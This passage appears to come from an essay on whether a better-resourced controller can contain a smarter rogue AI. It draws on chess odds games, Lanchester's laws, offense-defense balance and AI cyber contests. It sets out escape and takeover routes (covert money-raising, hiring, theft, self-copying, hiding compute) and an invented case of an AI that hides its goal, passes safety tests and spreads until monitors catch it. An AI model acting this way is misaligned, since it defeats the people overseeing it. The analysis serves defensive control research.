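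Kaufman used the event to estimate that, in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela if it gave up a rook, and a player rated about 2600 if it gave up a knight. Leela's normal rating is above 3600, so a rook offsets a gap of roughly 1,200 Elo points and a knight about 1,000. These figures are rough because people and engines get their ratings in separate competitions, and Leela was moving faster than it does in slow engine games. Still, the contrast with the Stockfish experiment is large. An opponent that accounts for a player's typical mistakes can overcome a much bigger disadvantage than one that doesn't.

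The first missing piece seems to weaken the chess engine Leela the most. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that each further point of material is worth about 70 Elo points. At that rate, a controller that already has a large lead in resources would gain little by adding to it.

Extra thinking time may help more than extra resources. Kaufman estimates that, at rook odds, people play about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz, three times the difference he found between rook odds and knight odds. A controller that can't think faster can sometimes slow the contest down. The day's delay on large bank transfers, for example, also gives the bank's staff time to think.

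### Choosing the position and accepting draws

A person can also steer the game towards positions that suit people. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster with a rating of 2473, played eight slow games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he won the first two by blocking the board with rows of pawns, creating the closed positions that engines have long handled badly. After losing the fifth game, he played safely to protect his lead. He accepted draws in two games in which he was ahead, and won the match 4.5–3.5.

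A weaker player with extra material can draw much more easily than win. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more games than they lost, over 30 blitz games in a row, against a version of the chess engine Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that players found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually repeated moves when far behind. Wins took more than 70 moves on average. Only one of the grandmasters and international masters who tried came out ahead: Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, who won by 20 points to 14. A controller in a strong position may have the easier task, closer to drawing than to winning, because it often needs only to keep what it has.

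However, a large lead doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela, and some lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious error, then erased the rest of the lead through smaller errors. People who began a rook ahead still lost 18 of 31 games.

Taking away more pieces eventually makes the game easy. A reader commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from many different handicaps, says he had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life. He beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once it was down to a few pieces, he could check every move it might make. A small domain gives this advantage, and a controller can sometimes create one by taking away a competitor's tools.

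The collection probably makes Leela look better than it is. People who start winning often move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. Many also play as fast as Leela, and so play worse than usual.

The number of extra pieces needed to make up for weaker play can also change quickly. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won 7–3 against a version of Leela that started without a knight and had no special training for it. By January 2025, specially trained versions had beaten another grandmaster 9.5–4.5 in fast games at the same handicap. The change of opponent and the time limits may explain part of the difference. But a controller with enough resources to handle this year's agents could have too few once someone trains an agent on the controller's mistakes.

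### Positions that nobody can win

A chess engine will lose if it is missing enough pieces, however well it plays. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel applies this point to AI in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a machine 100 times smarter than people at every problem people can solve, and writes that even someone with little practice at chess will beat it if it has only a king and pawns.

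Hoel's second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players collect resources and build armies. He thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat the machine consistently, because its factories wouldn't build any faster even if it thought 100 times faster. His last example is an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which one agent with few resources has to defeat all of humanity. He says no strategy wins it consistently. He also argues that intelligence often matters less in more complicated games, because small errors make predictions unreliable and numbers count for more.

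He is right that some positions can't be won. A player with only a king, for example, can never checkmate anyone. But it is hard to know which positions these are, and people seem to guess badly. For decades, nearly everyone wrongly assumed that an extra rook was enough for a chess master to beat any computer in a slow game. The 30-second figure for StarCraft is also a guess.

The usual reply to Hoel is that real contests allow moves that chess doesn't. A chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces or invent a stronger one, but an agent in the real world can earn money, hire people, persuade some of its enemies to help it, or develop a technology that nobody else has. If it can do these things unnoticed, it may escape its hopeless position before anyone attacks.

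Hoel's readers raised similar objections. One thought people were more likely to hand over control than to lose it in a war, because they would gradually let AI make their decisions. By the time its goals turned out to be bad, humanity would be the side that couldn't win. Another responded to Hoel's point that no agent can predict next week's weather by saying that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast. This reader also pointed out that the word "consistently" matters, since a plan that usually fails may still succeed once.

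Hoel's argument therefore works best when somebody discovers a lone competitor early and it can't easily gain resources. The write-up of the Stockfish experiment makes a similar point about a rogue AI that still depends on people for its electricity and servers. A controller with a large lead in resources should use that lead while the competitor is still in this position, and should guard money, computing power and anything else that would let the competitor escape it.

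### Numbers against quality

Copies of an AI are cheap to make once it exists, so a controller might use a large number of simple agents against a few clever ones. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical model of such battles. Suppose *A* soldiers fight *B* soldiers. Each soldier on the first side puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each on the second side puts *b* out of action:

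d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

As the battle goes on, *aA*² and *bB*² both fall at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them never changes. The side that starts with the larger value wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers.

A side with three times as many agents can therefore match one whose agents are each nine times as effective. If a competitor has 100 agents and each is nine times as effective as one of the controller's, its strength is 9 × 100², or 90,000. The controller can match this with 300 agents. With 400, it wins and has about 265 left. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's attacks over more targets.

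The square law assumes that every agent can attack any enemy at any time and moves on to a new target as soon as one is out of action. It also assumes that nobody retreats, surrenders, gets reinforcements or learns anything during the battle. If the agents can fight only one against one, as in a narrow mountain pass, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. Each side's strength is then its number of agents multiplied by the effectiveness of each agent. The competitor's 100 agents have a strength of 900, and the controller's 400 agents lose.

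A clever competitor can get a similar result by splitting up the controller's forces. Suppose the 300 simple agents are in three groups of 100, and all 100 of the competitor's agents attack each group in turn. Under the square law, the competitor destroys all 300 and loses only about 18 of its own. Better reasoning helps a competitor arrange battles like this, so a controller that relies on numbers has to be able to bring its agents together quickly.

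Many simple agents and one advanced agent can also produce the same average result while differing greatly in how much their results vary. Suppose two groups steal from each other's accounts. One has 1,000 simple agents, each with a 1% chance per day of stealing £1. The other has one advanced agent with a 50% chance per day of stealing £20. Both groups steal £10 a day on average, but the simple agents nearly always take between £4 and £17 in total, while the advanced agent takes either nothing or £20. If losing £20 in one day would put the victim out of business, the advanced agent has a 50% chance of causing that each day, while the simple agents together have a chance of about 1 in 300.

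Many simple agents are therefore better than a single advanced agent at wearing down an opponent, but worse at delivering a sudden fatal attack. A controller could use simple agents to make a competitor's business unprofitable, but it would still have to protect itself from a single fatal attack. Like a group of guardians, the 1,000 agents are this dependable only if they act independently.

### When more effort favours the defender

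In some contests, a controller can hold out with fewer resources than its competitor uses, because defending takes less than attacking. The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome a given investment in defence. Encrypting data takes far less computing power than breaking the encryption. But a pipeline through a desert is expensive to protect, because the defender has to watch all of it while the attacker needs to reach only one point.

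In a 2019 paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some contests, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their examples is a land invasion. When both armies are small, the attackers can go through gaps in the defence, but when both are large enough, the defenders can cover the whole border.

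Their other main example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a month of searching gives either side a 50% chance of finding any particular one. Both sides search for the same length of time before the program goes into use, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. This illustrative calculation shows how many flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses, on average:

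| Months of searching | Both search equally fast | Attacker searches twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When both sides have searched for flaws for only a few days, an attacker that works twice as fast has twice as many to use. After ten months, its extra speed makes almost no difference because nearly all the flaws are gone. With enough time and computing power, a defender that reasons more slowly can therefore become almost as safe as a faster one.

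Even then, the chance that at least one dangerous flaw remains is about 9%. The defender needs about 13 months to reduce that to 1%, which may be too long if the program changes every few weeks and each change adds new flaws. The calculation also holds only if the defender would eventually find every flaw. If some flaws depend on ideas that the defender can't understand, more searching won't remove them.

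### Where attackers have the advantage

In *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, Barten and Martin estimate the balance in several domains. They call their estimates speculative, and they used AI to help write about half of the article.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now? | What could help defenders? | What is uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Attackers, strongly | Faster detection and treatments | Whether detection can keep up |
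| Cybersecurity | Attackers, moderately | Verified code and automatic repairs | Whether verification works for large systems |
| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Tools for checking claims | Whether the truth tends to win |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that spot manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical infrastructure | Depends on the situation | Surveillance and stronger buildings | How fast defenders can respond |
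| Control of resources | Uncertain | Trusted AI in important industries | How many resources a takeover needs |

Defenders don't have a clear advantage anywhere in the table. Barten and Martin believe that a single defeat could allow a takeover, so a good average across domains would not reassure them. On that view, a controller should spend its next pound on the domain where it is most exposed, even if the money would achieve more elsewhere.

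A lead in resources may not be enough, as the last row shows. Trusted AI systems could do most of the profitable, lawful work, leaving little for a rogue AI to earn, but it could still steal, and use stolen money to hire people. Barten and Martin also suspect that an AI might need only a small share of the economy to take over.

### Why good AIs may fail to stop bad ones

In a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI researcher Steve Byrnes argued that even if most AI systems are on people's side, their owners may not let them use everything they have. People may forbid a trusted AI to do anything illegal or alarming, while an AI that nobody controls has no such limits. Destroying things is also often easier than protecting them.

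Barten and Martin work out what these legal limits could mean. They compare a defensive AI with five kinds of organisation:

- A private security company can protect its clients' computers but may have few rights outside them.
- A police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only within its own territory.
- An army can act abroad, but this may start a war.
- A security service can act secretly, with a similar risk if anyone finds out.
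- A government can use all the powers that its constitution allows, but an AI with those powers would itself be hard to control.

If an AI could gain power through persuasion without breaking any law, police might have no right to stop it, however intelligent they were. New laws could give defenders more powers, but those powers might also threaten the people they are meant to protect.

Obeying the law also brings advantages. A defensive AI can openly raise money, employ people, use official channels and work with the authorities. A rogue AI has to hide while it does the same things, and hiding takes time and money. Whether these advantages outweigh the legal limits depends on how quickly governments act. For example, a controller that has to wait six months for a court order can't make much use of a large budget in the first week.

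Seth Herd, a commenter on the article, thought defences like those in the table could work for a while against AI of roughly human ability, but not against AI that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. He expected them to provide months or years of extra safety, which could be valuable if people used the time to build something better.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A controller doesn't always have to beat a competitor at what the competitor does best. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a proposal on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to gain overwhelming power by building a superintelligent AI, its rivals can sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every country knows this, each has a reason not to try.

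Sabotage requires the power to disrupt a project, which is very different from the ability to build a better one. Training an advanced AI takes large data centres, enormous amounts of electricity and months of work. A country with much weaker AI may still be able to interrupt one of these. It may only need to make progress so slow and expensive that an agreement looks better, without destroying the project permanently.

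The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. They might miss it if the builders hide a data centre or find a way to reach the same result with much less computing power. Rivals also have to agree roughly on which projects go too far. Otherwise one country may attack what another regards as ordinary research, which could start a war.

Deterrence by sabotage is more useful against a government or company than against an AI that has already escaped. Governments have territory, buildings and people to lose. An AI with copies on thousands of computers may have no single place that its opponents could disrupt. Stopping it would mean finding nearly all the copies, which is again a search for something that a clever opponent is hiding.

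Weaker competitors can also sabotage the controller. A controller that depends on one huge data centre would be an easy target, even for an agent that could never match its reasoning. It could reduce this danger by spreading its work over many sites, but each site would then need protection.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Cybersecurity offers the most direct tests of these arguments, because researchers can run attacking and defending programs on the same systems. In 2025, Balassone and colleagues set AI agents against each other in 23 contests where each team had to protect its own computer while breaking into its opponent's. The attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time, while the defending agents repaired a flaw 54.3% of the time, so defence looked easier.

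That advantage depended on a generous definition of success, which included repairs that stopped an attack by breaking the service they were meant to protect. When the researchers counted only repairs that left the service working, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. When they also required the defenders to keep out every intruder, it fell to 15.2%. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, though with so few contests, a real difference could have gone undetected. The fall still shows how much harder it is to prevent every intrusion than to prevent some.

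Defenders have a better chance when they can search before an attack begins. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, so defenders could afford to repeat such searches many times.

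The finalists still missed 16 planted flaws between them. Repairs also protect nobody until someone installs them. A controller with authority over the computers it protects could install repairs within hours, whereas an adviser that must persuade thousands of separate owners may wait years. This difference doesn't depend on how well either of them reasons. AI systems have improved greatly since these tests, so the success rates are out of date for both sides.

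A defender that misses a flaw can still stop the attack later. In an invented example from Barten and Martin, an AI that manages deliveries hides its real goal, passes every safety test, and then starts copying itself onto other computers. Security programs detect unusual traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the AI is using more computing power than its work should need. Operators disconnect it before it can spread much further. They don't have to know its plan, because they can see that its behaviour doesn't match its job.

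Long attacks are particularly vulnerable to this kind of monitoring. Suppose an attacker needs five steps to cause serious damage, and the controller has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The attacker gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time. If better monitoring raises the chance of noticing each step to 50%, the attacker gets through only about 3% of the time. A controller can often improve its monitoring by buying more sensors and storing more records, without reasoning any better. But if the first step does permanent damage, the controller has only one chance to notice the attack, and must do so before that step is complete.
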